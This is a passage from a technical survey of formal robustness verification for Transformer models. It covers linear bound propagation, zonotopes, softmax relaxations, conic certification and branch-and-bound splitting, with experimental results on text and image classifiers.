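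The planes do not reflect that r falls as e₁ rises, the same dependency problem seen with swish and GELU. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly notes that CROWN cannot use the constraint that the weights sum to one. DeepT also splits softmax into exponentials and a reciprocal, according to Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, instead derives bounds for the function as a whole.

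### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

CROWN's backward substitution takes a lot of computation in a Transformer, because after an attention layer every position depends on every other. For a network with m sublayers and n words, it needs on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices, one for each pair of sublayers and each pair of positions.

Shi and colleagues avoid tracking pairs of positions by propagating bounds forward through attention. They first bound the queries, keys and values above and below by linear functions of the perturbed embeddings. They then carry these bounds through the scores, exponentials, division and weighted sum, keeping them as linear functions of the input. For a neuron in a later layer, the verifier substitutes backward only as far as the nearest attention layer, where it inserts the stored functions to get bounds in terms of the input. This reduces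 the number of matrices to the order of m²n, up to 32 times fewer for a 32-word sentence.

Using the forward method everywhere would be faster still, but its bounds are looser. Suppose a neuron h lies between two linear functions L and U of the input, and a later layer computes h − h. Backward substitution cancels the two terms and gives exactly 0. The forward method has already replaced h with its bounds, so it can only bound the result between L − U and U − L. Real networks often combine related neurons with opposite signs, and backward substitution lets part of the error cancel.

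To measure the trade-off, Shi and colleagues used models with hidden layers a quarter of the usual size, because the fully backward method was too slow for larger ones. When one word in a Yelp review was perturbed under the ℓ∞ norm, the fully backward method certified an average radius of 0.136 in 144 seconds. The mixed method certified the same radius in 26 seconds, while the fully forward method took 13 seconds but certified only 0.084. Across two datasets and three norms, the mixed method was five to eight times as fast as the backward one, with practically identical average radii.

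The saving depends on how many input values can change. With one perturbed word, each stored function needs only as many coefficients as the word's embedding has entries. In an image, every pixel can change. ViT-Base has 150,528 input values, and each layer outputs 197 tokens of 768 numbers. The lower bounds for one layer's output would therefore need about 23 billion coefficients, or 91 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the upper bounds would need the same amount.

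### Certified radii on short sentences

Shi and colleagues ran their main experiments on sentiment classifiers with one, two or three layers, which they trained from scratch. Each layer had four attention heads, a hidden size of 256 for attention and 512 for the feedforward part, and ReLU instead of GELU. They also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation because it loosened the bounds. They left out large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

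Shi and colleagues used Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). For each model, they took ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words, perturbed one word at a time, and searched for the largest radius at which the proof still succeeded. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the model's answer, which is an upper limit on the certified radius.

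The table gives the average certified radius and, in brackets, that radius as a percentage of this upper limit. The ℓ2 norm measures Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all entries of the embedding.

| Data | Norm | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | ℓ1 | 1.809 (13%) | 0.512 (3%) | 0.284 (2%) |
| | ℓ2 | 0.483 (48%) | 0.149 (14%) | 0.072 (7%) |
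| | ℓ∞ | 0.043 (27%) | 0.013 (8%) | 0.006 (3%) |
| SST | ℓ1 | 2.689 (30%) | 1.969 (24%) | 1.031 (13%) |
| | ℓ2 | 0.454 (69%) | 0.315 (50%) | 0.173 (29%) |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.036 (32%) | 0.024 (23%) | 0.014 (13%) |

The baseline was interval bound propagation, which passes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. On Yelp, its average radius was 0.00031 with one layer, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ with two and 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ with three. Linear bounds gave a radius about 1,600 times larger on the one-layer model under the ℓ2 norm, and about 100 million times larger on the three-layer model. The comparison with the upper limit is more informative because this baseline is extremely weak.

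That limit barely changes with depth. For Yelp under the ℓ2 norm, it is 1.005, 1.103 and 1.090 for one, two and three layers, while the certified radius falls to less than a sixth of its one-layer value. The radius more likely shrinks because the bounds become looser than because deeper models are more fragile, since greater fragility would be expected to lower the limit too. Some doubt remains because the limit counts only embeddings of actual words, and a misclassified point between words could lie much closer to the input.

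Shi and colleagues conclude that their results are similar in quality to earlier work on feedforward networks, where upper limits were about ten times the certified radii. The ratio is below ten for all the SST models. The comparison holds less well for the three-layer Yelp model, where the ratio is 15 under the ℓ2 norm, 31 under ℓ∞ and 53 under ℓ1.

Perturbing two words at once reduces the radii further. On sentences of at most 16 words, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 for the three Yelp models and 0.229, 0.149 and 0.083 for the SST models.

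The radii do give some information about the classifier. The prediction should be sensitive to words with small certified radii, and Shi and colleagues tested this on 100 SST sentences with a one-layer model. The dataset labels each word from very negative to very positive, so they used its distance from neutral, between 0 and 2, to measure importance. The words with the smallest radii had an average importance of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for those with the largest gradients. The words with the largest radii averaged 0.01, compared with 0.40 for those with the smallest gradients.

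### Zonotopes

DeepT is based on abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a computation on sets of values instead of single values. DeepT represents these sets as zonotopes, in which every quantity is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Different quantities share the same noise terms. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls such quantities affine forms with common generators.

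The two-pixel network used earlier to explain CROWN shows why sharing matters. Both pixels range from 0 to 1, so x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are noise terms. The inputs to its two neurons are then

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂  
z₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂.

The range of a quantity is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients, so z₁ and z₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Their sum is ε₁, which also lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic would give −2 to 2 because it does not track that both depend on the same pixels. Bonaert and colleagues note that sums, differences and scaling by constants are all exact in this representation, so fixed matrices and residual connections introduce no approximation error.

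A zonotope stores the error from approximating a nonlinear function as a new noise term. For GELU between −1 and 1, the earlier bounds of 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.341 become 0.5z + 0.171 + 0.171ε₃. The two bounding lines must be parallel because the new term can only shift the result up or down, whereas CROWN's two lines can have different slopes. Singh, Gehr and colleagues had already built DeepZ, a zonotope verifier for networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). DeepT adds rules for attention operations, including the dot product and softmax.

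A zonotope can bound a product by multiplying out. For the ranges in the earlier example, x = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y = ε₂, which gives

xy = 1.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₁ε₂.

The first part is linear and stays as it is. The product of noise terms lies between −1 and 1, so a new noise term ε₃ can replace it:

xy = 1.5y + 0.5ε₃.

The product therefore lies between 1.5y − 0.5 and 1.5y + 0.5. The lower bound is the average of the two lower planes found earlier, and the upper bound is the average of the two upper planes. The gap between these bounds is 1 over the whole rectangle, whereas the planes used by Shi and colleagues have a gap of 0 along the edge x = 1 and 2 along the edge x = 2.

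When x and y share a noise term, a zonotope can use it to bound their product more tightly. If y were ε₁ instead of ε₂, the nonlinear part would be 0.5ε₁², which lies between 0 and 0.5 because a square is never negative. The gap would fall from 1 to 0.5. Queries and keys come from the same image or sentence, so their noise terms overlap heavily.

A classical zonotope represents an ℓ∞ ball of images exactly, but it fits an ℓ2 ball badly. In an embedding with 256 entries, the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball has corners 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, and a verifier that used this box would also have to prove robustness for the points outside the ball. DeepT's main new idea is the multi-norm zonotope, which *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* describes as an extension of the classical zonotope to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations.

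To represent such a ball exactly, a limit must apply to a group of noise terms jointly, for example by requiring that their squares add up to at most 1. The range of a quantity then depends on the norm. If a quantity has 256 noise coefficients of 0.1 each, independent noise terms can move it by up to 25.6, terms with a joint ℓ2 limit by up to 1.6, and terms with a joint ℓ1 limit by up to 0.1. Shi and colleagues also distinguish between norms when they compute numerical bounds from their linear functions of the input.

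The drawback of zonotopes is that they grow, because rules for activation functions add new generators, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out. Every later quantity may depend on all of these generators. With just one new generator for each of ViT-Base's 5.6 million attention scores, the representation would soon be too large to store, even before counting the exponentials and GELUs.

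A verifier can limit this growth by merging noise terms. For each quantity, it adds up the absolute coefficients of the removed terms and uses the total as the coefficient of a single new term that no other quantity uses. If it removes ε₂ from the two-neuron example, the result is z₁ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ and z₂ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₄. Each neuron keeps its range from −1 to 1, but the range of their sum doubles to −2 to 2 because the neurons no longer share ε₂. The merge is always sound, and it loses the least precision when the removed terms have small coefficients.

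Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certified average radii 28 times as large as the state of the art at the time. If the comparison was with linear bounds like those of Shi and colleagues, a gain this large can't have come from shallow models, where the certified radii were already close to the upper limit. On the one-layer SST model under the ℓ2 norm, for example, the certified radius was 69% of the upper limit, so even a perfect verifier could have increased it by a factor of only about 1.4. Deeper models left far more room for improvement because the earlier bounds on them were very loose.

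DeepT was also the first system to certify Transformers on long sequences in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Ten words with two synonyms each already allow 59,049 combinations, but a set that encloses the embeddings of all the synonyms covers every combination in one pass. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sequences for which checking each combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. This result is easier to interpret than a radius in embedding space, because each substitution produces a sentence that someone could write.

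### Why depth is so costly

As in other networks, loose bounds in an early layer loosen the bounds in all later layers, and attention makes this worse. Ranges that are too wide loosen the planes that bound the scores, which in turn loosens the bounds on the exponentials, the reciprocal and finally the weighted sum. The gap between each product and its bounding planes also grows with the widths of both factors' ranges.

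A later experiment suggests how much of the loss comes from this repetition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* used a synthetic four-layer transformer and a different kind of zonotope from DeepT's, passing each layer's result to the next. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified 12.5% of queries of one type at layer 2 and none at layer 3. At a radius of 0.01, it certified none at either layer.

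Another method approximated all the layers before the one under study with a single linear function, fitted at the unperturbed input, and bounded the remaining error. For the same type of query, its results were within 7.5 percentage points of an upper limit from random sampling and PGD attacks at every layer and radius, so most of the layer-by-layer method's failures were due to its bounds rather than the network. The test used only 40 queries per setting, and the error bound contains a product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector), which may become very large in a trained network.

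There is still no general theory of how fast these errors shrink with the radius. For a single product, halving the ranges of both factors divides the gap by four. For a whole attention layer, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) classifies interval bounds as first-order, meaning their error shrinks in proportion to the radius. It states that no one has established an order of accuracy for linear bound propagation or zonotopes.

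## Tighter bounds for softmax attention

The first transformer verifiers bounded softmax one operation at a time, which ignores the dependence between its numerator and denominator. Later methods preserve more of this dependence by bounding larger pieces of attention. Some bound the whole softmax function, others bound the softmax-weighted sum of values, and the most recent one bounds an entire attention head.

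### Softmax as a single function

Wei and colleagues divide the numerator and the denominator of softmax by exp(s₁), so that the weight of token 1 depends only on differences between scores:

a₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠1} exp(s_j − s₁)).

They look for a convex function below this weight and a concave function above it. Any tangent plane to either function is a valid linear bound, so the verifier can linearise just once, at the end.

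Wei and colleagues' simplest pair of bounds uses the two steps of the formula, the exponentials and the reciprocal, which are both convex. For the lower bound, they replace each exponential with its chord and leave the reciprocal exact. For the upper bound, they leave the exponentials exact and replace the reciprocal with its chord. A second pair starts from the logarithm of the weight, which is minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is also convex, so the same method works with the formula split into different steps.

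Take the earlier example of two tokens whose exponentials each lie between 1 and 3, so that their scores lie between 0 and about 1.1 and each weight lies between 0.25 and 0.75. When the two scores are equal, both weights are exactly 0.5. At that point the bounds on one weight are:

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Linear at every step | 0.333 | 0.751 |
| Exponential and reciprocal | 0.375 | 0.625 |
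| Log-sum-exp | 0.433 | 0.565 |

The upper bound from stepwise linearisation is no tighter here than the constant 0.75. Tangents to the log-sum-exp bounds at this point keep the sum of the two weights between 0.866 and 1.131, whereas the stepwise planes in the earlier calculation allowed sums from 0.75 to 2.33.

Wei and colleagues proved that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal one, which is never looser than the stepwise one. For lower bounds, they proved that log-sum-exp is never looser than exponential-reciprocal only for two tokens, and there are exceptions with more. They offer two log-sum-exp lower bounds. One of them, LSE*, measures every score relative to the token with the highest midpoint score and works better when one token receives about 90% of the attention or more.

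The bounds were tested on three small self-attention networks, trained on MNIST digits with adversarial examples, by running bound propagation on the first 500 test images. The table gives the percentage of images certified with stepwise linear bounds and with tangents to the LSE* bounds.

| Network (accuracy) | ε = 4/256 | ε = 5/256 | ε = 6/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 74.0 → 84.0 | 67.8 → 81.2 | 61.2 → 76.4 |
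| Medium (98.2%) | 60.0 → 84.6 | 30.0 → 71.6 | 11.0 → 46.0 |
| Large (99%) | 42.0 → 70.8 | 13.0 → 41.2 | 1.6 → 11.6 |

Most of the gain comes from linearising once rather than step by step. On the medium network at 5/256, the exponential-reciprocal bounds raise the share from 30.0% to 62.4% while using the same decomposition as the stepwise bounds. The log-sum-exp form adds another nine percentage points.

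On a text classifier trained on SST-2 movie reviews, the new bounds made much less difference. At a radius of 0.04 in embedding space, all four kinds of bound certified 63.2% of the instances, and at 0.16 the new bounds raised the share only from 26.4% to 28.2%. Wei and colleagues still used the older planes to bound the products inside attention, and they name tighter bounds for these products as future work.

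Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *GaLileo* (2024), also relax softmax as one function, but they bound it directly with linear functions. They tested text models of several depths and widths on SST and Yelp. GaLileo certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of CROWN-BaF, the mixed backward and forward method of Shi and colleagues, in a similar running time. That figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical gain. The code is not public, so later comparisons rely on a reimplementation.

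The auto_LiRPA library now uses the bounds of Wei and colleagues by default, so a recent paper that reports CROWN or α-CROWN results on attention may already include them in its baseline.

### The exact worst case over a score box

Suppose an attention row has three tokens with values 1, 0 and −1, and the verifier has only the bounds −0.5 and 0.5 on each score. It must compute an upper bound on the weighted sum of the values, a₁ − a₃, where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i.

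The weight a₁ is largest when the first score is 0.5 and the other two are −0.5, which gives 0.576. The weight a₃ is smallest when the third score is −0.5 and the other two are 0.5, which gives 0.155. Bounding the two weights separately therefore gives

a₁ − a₃ ≤ 0.576 − 0.155 = 0.421.

These are the best possible bounds on the individual weights, but the two extremes can't occur together. The second token's score must be low for a₁ to reach 0.576 and high for a₃ to fall to 0.155. Requiring the weights to add up to one doesn't rule out this combination, because the second token's weight can be the remaining 0.269.

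Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, bound the weighted sum itself, and they do so exactly. They fix all scores except one and write y for the exponential of the remaining score s_i. The weighted sum is then

(c_i y + A) / (y + D),

where c_i is the value of token i, A is the sum of the other tokens' values times their exponentials, and D is the sum of those exponentials. The derivative with respect to y has the sign of c_i D − A, which doesn't depend on y. Raising one score thus moves the weighted sum steadily in one direction, and the maximum can always be found with that score at one end of its range. Since this holds for every score, the maximum lies at a corner of the box.

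A box with K scores has 2^K corners, but almost all of them can be ruled out. Let M be the maximum of the weighted sum. Attention given to a token with a value above M pulls the sum up, so that token's score must be at its upper end. A token with a value below M must have its score at its lower end. M isn't known in advance, but it must fall somewhere in the order when the tokens are sorted from highest value to lowest. The verifier only has to try each possible cut in that order, with the scores before the cut at their upper ends and those after it at their lower ends.

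In the example there are four cuts:

| Scores at 0.5 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| first token | 0.364 |
| first and second | 0.267 |
| all three | 0 |

The exact maximum is 0.364, about 13% below the bound from separate weights. A row of ViT-Base has 197 tokens, so finding the maximum requires checking 198 candidates instead of about 2 × 10⁵⁹ corners. With running totals of the exponentials, each candidate takes little computation to evaluate, so sorting takes most of the time, which grows as K log K.

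Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also point out that no sound method can compute a tighter bound from the values and the score intervals alone. That information does not rule out any point of the box, including the corner where the weighted sum is 0.364.

In a network, each coefficient c_j is the effect of token j's value on the margin. The verifier, Vertex-CROWN, obtains these coefficients by backward substitution and the score intervals from ordinary CROWN bounds. Because the coefficients vary with the image, it uses the lower limit of each one to compute a lower bound on the margin. This is sound because attention weights are never negative. The verifier then solves each row exactly and adds the results.

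### Results of Vertex-Softmax

The simplest trained models in the experiments split an MNIST image into patches, apply attention and classify the result with a linear map. The figures below are shares of correctly classified images. A radius of 0.03 is a little under 8 grey levels.

| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
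| | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Going from two digits to ten adds far more difficulty to verification than going from 16 tokens to 49. With ten digits, the model is also less accurate (87.5%, compared with about 99%), and the proof has to cover nine margins instead of one.

A second group of models adds a residual connection and an MLP after the attention, forming a single block in the style of a Vision Transformer. For these models, the verifier computes both the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each margin and keeps the higher one. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised the certified share of images from 5.6% to 14.0% at a radius of 0.02 for a model with 70.8% accuracy, but only from 45.6% to 48.4% at 0.01. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the certified share rose from 0.4% to 2.6% at 0.01 for a model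 with only 34.6% accuracy. These shares count misclassified images as failures.

So the exact solution helps most when the score intervals are wide. When they are narrow, softmax is nearly linear over the box and the older relaxation is already good.

The sorting takes about 0.0002 seconds per image on an MNIST block. But the combined verifier takes 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for plain CROWN, because it must first compute the bounds on scores, values and the MLP that feed into the sorted sum.

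Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared Vertex-CROWN with slower methods on small synthetic attention blocks. In one setting with four tokens and a radius of 0.05, it certified 62.5% of 24 instances. Both α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 600 seconds certified 50.0%. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 seconds per instance, α-CROWN 1.5 and branch and bound 268. The sample is small, and the researchers selected the settings. On a trained block with several heads and a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% at a radius of 0.03 and Vertex-CROWN 33.7%. At 0.05, α-CROWN certified 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN 16.3%.

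A separate test on synthetic score boxes isolates the softmax step. With 16 tokens, the average lower bound on the margin was −0.539 with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues, −0.460 with the reimplementation of GaLileo and −0.428 with the exact solution. The ranking was the same with four and eight tokens. With 32 or more tokens, neither the log-sum-exp bounds nor the exact solution certified any of 600 instances, although the exact bounds were closer to the best attack.

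### What score intervals cannot capture

Even the exact bound over the score box can be far from the network's true bound, because the box contains combinations of scores that no image produces. Suppose the first and third tokens in the example have identical keys. Their scores are then always equal, their contributions cancel, and the weighted sum is 0 for every image. The score intervals are unchanged, so the exact bound over the box is still 0.364. Real keys are seldom identical, but all scores in a row share one query, and changing that query moves many of them together.

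Scores can also depend on values. Suppose one token has score t and value 1 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5, and a second token has score 0 and value 0. Bounding the first token's value and attention weight separately gives maxima of 1.5 and 0.622, so the bound on the output is their product, 0.934. But the value is 1.5 only at t = −0.5, where the weight is 0.378, and the true maximum output is 0.566.

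*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* uses such a pair of tokens to prove that the problem comes from the information used, not the method. If the first token's score and value varied independently over the same ranges, the output could reach 0.934, so any bound that uses only those ranges must allow for that value.

It is hard to say how much each of these effects matters in practice, because measuring them requires knowing the true worst case. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured them on a few tiny networks, using a dense grid of inputs to approximate the true worst case. For a single attention row, replacing the log-sum-exp bounds with the exact solution tightened the lower bound by 0.048. The bound was still loose by 0.205, and 0.157 of that came from treating values separately from scores. When they added a ReLU layer after the attention, its relaxation alone contributed 0.625.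 In these examples, softmax was a minor source of error even before they solved it exactly.

### Adjustable planes for the products

The score intervals come from bounds on products of queries and keys. Huang and colleagues tighten these bounds and leave the treatment of softmax unchanged. They adapt the bounding planes to each proof, since the best planes depend on where the worst input lies.

The algebra is simplest if both factors are shifted and scaled to run from −1 to 1. Call them u and v. The two lower planes of Shi and colleagues are then u + v − 1 and −u − v − 1. Weighted averages of the two have the form

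uv ≥ α(u + v) − 1, with α between −1 and 1.

All of these planes have the same smallest average distance from the surface, which is 1. Huang and colleagues use gradient steps to tune α separately for each product.

Their other family of planes comes from a curved bound. Since u² and v² are at most 1,

uv = (u + v)²/2 − (u² + v²)/2 ≥ (u + v)²/2 − 1.

The right-hand side is convex, and its average distance from the surface is only 2/3. Huang and colleagues proved that no convex quadratic lower bound does better. The verifier needs planes, however, so it uses a tangent to this bound and tunes the point of contact. At a point where u + v = t, the tangent is

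uv ≥ t(u + v) − t²/2 − 1.

For t between −1 and 1, this plane lies t²/2 below the weighted average with α = t. For t outside this range, it lies on or below one of the two original planes. The curved bound therefore loses its advantage once the verifier linearises it, and the weighted averages are at least as good for any individual product.

The experiments agree with this. Huang and colleagues reused the set-up of Shi and colleagues, with one perturbed word at a time, and took their backward method as the baseline. In their account, DeepT is faster than this method but does not certify more. The average ℓ∞ radii were:

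| Data | Layers | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Weighted averages | Gain of weighted averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0269 | 0.0275 | 5% |
| | 2 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 | 0.0173 | 5% |
| | 3 | 0.0103 | 0.0107 | 0.0112 | 9% |
| SST | 1 | 0.0346 | 0.0320 | 0.0348 | 1% |
| | 2 | 0.0244 | 0.0246 | 0.0249 | 2% |
| | 3 | 0.0204 | 0.0205 | 0.0210 | 3% |

The gains are modest but grow with depth. For a three-layer model at a fixed radius, the tuned bounds take up to 100 seconds per instance to compute, and the fixed ones take up to 21.

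In Huang and colleagues' experiment, their certified radius was larger than the baseline's in more than 85% of cases, usually by a few per cent. This is a weaker result than the one claimed in their introduction, that they can verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. An instance would change from unproved to proved only if the perturbation radius being tested fell in the narrow gap between the two certified radii.

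### A whole head in one relaxation

All the methods so far bound the scores first and use those bounds in a later step, which loses the links between tokens, scores and values. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* keeps these links by treating one head as a single optimisation problem.

It first asks what makes the problem hard, and the answer is not softmax. Let h_j be the effect of token j's value on the quantity to be bounded. The head's output is the sum of exp(s_j)h_j divided by the sum of exp(s_j), so it can exceed a number λ only if

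Σ_j exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0

for some allowed input. If the query is fixed, each term depends on one token only. The verifier can then maximise every term separately and search for the λ at which the total of these maxima is zero. That λ is the exact worst case, and it takes the link between a token's score and its value fully into account. In the example where the value falls as the score rises, it is 0.566.

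In a Vision Transformer, a pixel perturbation also changes the query, so the terms can no longer be separated, because they all depend on it. The paper proves that the problem is then NP-hard if the tokens vary in boxes, even with only two tokens and constant values. Approximation is hard too. If the score between the two tokens can vary over a range whose width is between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the true worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. Score ranges of that width are not unusual. For comparison, the scores in the three-token example had a range of 1.

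A relaxation can still be accurate when the perturbation is small. The conic method introduces a matrix of unknowns, one for each product of two varying quantities, such as a query entry times a key entry, or an attention weight times an entry of its token. For an actual input, this matrix has rank one because its entries are pairwise products of the same numbers. The rank-one condition is not convex, so the relaxation only requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which still constrains the products jointly. The scores and the head's output are linear functions of the matrix entries.

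The remaining operation is softmax, where the logarithm of weight a_j is t_j = s_j − log Σ_m exp(s_m). The relaxation enforces a_j ≥ exp(t_j) exactly with an exponential cone constraint, and replaces a_j ≤ exp(t_j) with an upper bound given by the chord of the exponential. It also requires the weights to sum to one. A standard semidefinite programming solver then computes the bound, and a correction step ensures that the bound is sound even though the solver's solution is approximate.

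The main theorem is that, for small radii, this bound differs from the true worst case by at most a constant times the radius squared. Halving the radius divides the error by four but only roughly halves the output's range, so the error shrinks relative to that range. The constant doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens or their dimension, only on the sizes of the weights and tokens and the spread of the values. The paper also constructs a case in which the error shrinks no faster than the radius squared.

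The main comparison covers all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model, on five short prompts. Each head received five tokens, and each token could move within a Euclidean ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the length of the token's vector. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the output's range, with the query allowed to vary. Error is measured against the best input that a local search found.

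| Radius (share of token length) | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

At the largest radius, the CROWN bound overestimated the worst case by about twice the range of the output. These CROWN bounds already include the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. The conic bound was tighter on every head tested, including those with a fixed query. But it took a median of 22 seconds per head, compared with 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN and under a second for α-CROWN.

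Increasing α-CROWN's optimisation steps from 20 to 500 did not narrow the gap, as the median ratio of its error to the conic error changed by less than 0.1%. The paper explains this with a lower bound on the error of any method that relaxes one operation at a time. Such a method adds up the worst cases of each operation, although there may be no single input that produces them all.

The variance inside layer normalisation is a simple case. If a token with 768 entries moves within a Euclidean ball, most of its entries can't be far from their starting values at the same time. Bounding each squared term separately ignores this and overestimates the added variance by a factor of 767. If every entry can instead vary independently within a box, many can be extreme at once, and the factor is only about 4. The tokens in a Vision Transformer under an ℓ∞ pixel perturbation fit neither description exactly,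 so these figures for GPT-2 don't transfer directly.

On GPT-2, the conic bound is accurate only for perturbations up to about 0.4% of a token's length, because the scores are so sensitive to them. Splitting the score ranges helps with larger perturbations. On one prompt, with 24 solver runs per head, it reduced the median error at a radius of 1% from 8.7% of the output's range to 2.0%.

### How close these methods come to a Vision Transformer

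None of these papers verifies a complete Vision Transformer with several layers. GaLileo and the method of Huang and colleagues have results only for text classifiers. Wei and colleagues verified one text model and small attention networks for digits, and the conic method covers single heads. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi come closest, but their image classifiers have no layer normalisation and only one block, so errors cannot build up from one block to the next.

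The exact solution for score boxes would scale easily to ViT-Base, since sorting 197 numbers is trivial, but the conic relaxation would not. For a head of GPT-2 small, which has the same dimensions as a head of ViT-Base, the relaxation's matrix has about 2,500 rows with 13 tokens, and the solver takes a median of 382 seconds. With the 197 tokens of ViT-Base, the matrix would have about 38,000 rows and 230 times as many entries, for one head at one query position. The paper describes a weaker version whose size grows linearly with the number of tokens, but doesn't measure how much less accurate it is.

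Better attention bounds would also leave the imprecision in the rest of the network. *DROWN*, by Zhang, Du and colleagues, describes the GaLileo group's next method, which tightens the bounds on the inputs of ReLU neurons. On Transformers, it certified radii up to 4.68 times as large as its baseline's, in about twice the time. Its baseline and test models may differ from GaLileo's, so the two methods' largest gains can't be ranked, but a gain of that size shows that bounds for text Transformers with ReLU lose much of their precision in the feedforward layers.

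## Branch and bound on any nonlinear operation: GenBaB

Tighter relaxations of attention still leave many instances undecided. For ReLU networks, the usual next step is to split neurons and bound each part separately. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi and colleagues extended splitting to any operation that has linear bounds, including products and divisions. Their method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that developed from α-CROWN and β-CROWN and won the yearly verification competition in 2023 and 2024. Splitting is still mainly used for ReLU networks, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes piecewise-linear activations as its typical use.

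### The search

GenBaB follows the usual branch-and-bound scheme. It first tries bound propagation with tuned slopes and splits the problem only if that fails. It then keeps a list of open subproblems, each with its own ranges for the neurons inside the network. In each round, it takes a subproblem, chooses a neuron with range [l, u] and a point p inside that range, and makes two copies, one with the range [l, p] and the other with [p, u]. Only copies without a positive lower bound on the margin return to the list, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. In practice, a GPU processes many subproblems at once, and the experiments on photographs had a time limit of 300 seconds.

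GenBaB splits the range of a quantity that enters a nonlinear operation, not the operation itself. In a transformer, one quantity often enters many operations. In ViT-Base, for example, each entry of a query vector appears in 197 products, one per key, so narrowing that entry's range tightens all 197 relaxations.

To save time, GenBaB doesn't recompute the ranges of later neurons after a split. It still includes the split in bound propagation, using β-CROWN's multipliers with the split point p in place of zero. For a neuron z and a multiplier β ≥ 0, it adds β(z − p) to the lower bound in the half where z ≤ p, and β(p − z) in the other half.

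In *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the method on twelve image classifiers with 100 instances each. That version verified 519 of the 1,200 instances with the multipliers and 456 without them.

### Where to cut

The best place to cut a curved function is less obvious than for ReLU. GenBaB chooses the point that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines on the two sides:

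P(p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dx + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dx.

The lines on each side also depend on p. For ReLU, this rule automatically picks zero, because the area there is 0.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the rule with a sine on the range from −2 to 3. The best cut is at 1.52, near the sine's peak, so the function mostly rises to the left of the cut and falls to the right. With the chord and tangent rules for S-shaped functions, the total area is about 1.79 after this cut, compared with about 2.85 after a cut at the midpoint, 0.5.

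Solving this problem during the search would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance and stores the answers in a table. For functions of one input, the table covers ranges between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, which gives about a million pairs of end points and takes up 4 MB. A product has two ranges, so four end points, and its table takes up 800 MB even with steps of 0.1. During verification, GenBaB looks up the nearest entry and uses the midpoint if the table has no valid one. GenBaB builds the tables once per network, which took 82 seconds for GELU networks and 746 seconds for Vision Transformers.

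For a product xy on its own, the table can't give a better branching point than the midpoint. If the ranges of x and y have widths w_x and w_y, the volume between the lower and upper planes is (w_x w_y)²/2. Splitting the range of x into parts of widths s and t replaces w_x² with s² + t² in the total volume, which is smallest when s = t.

Products benefit less from a cut than activation functions do. By the same formula, halving the range of x halves the gap between the planes at the centre of the rectangle. Halving the input range of GELU divides the gap between its chord and tangent by about four, and cutting a ReLU at zero removes the gap.

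### Which neuron to cut

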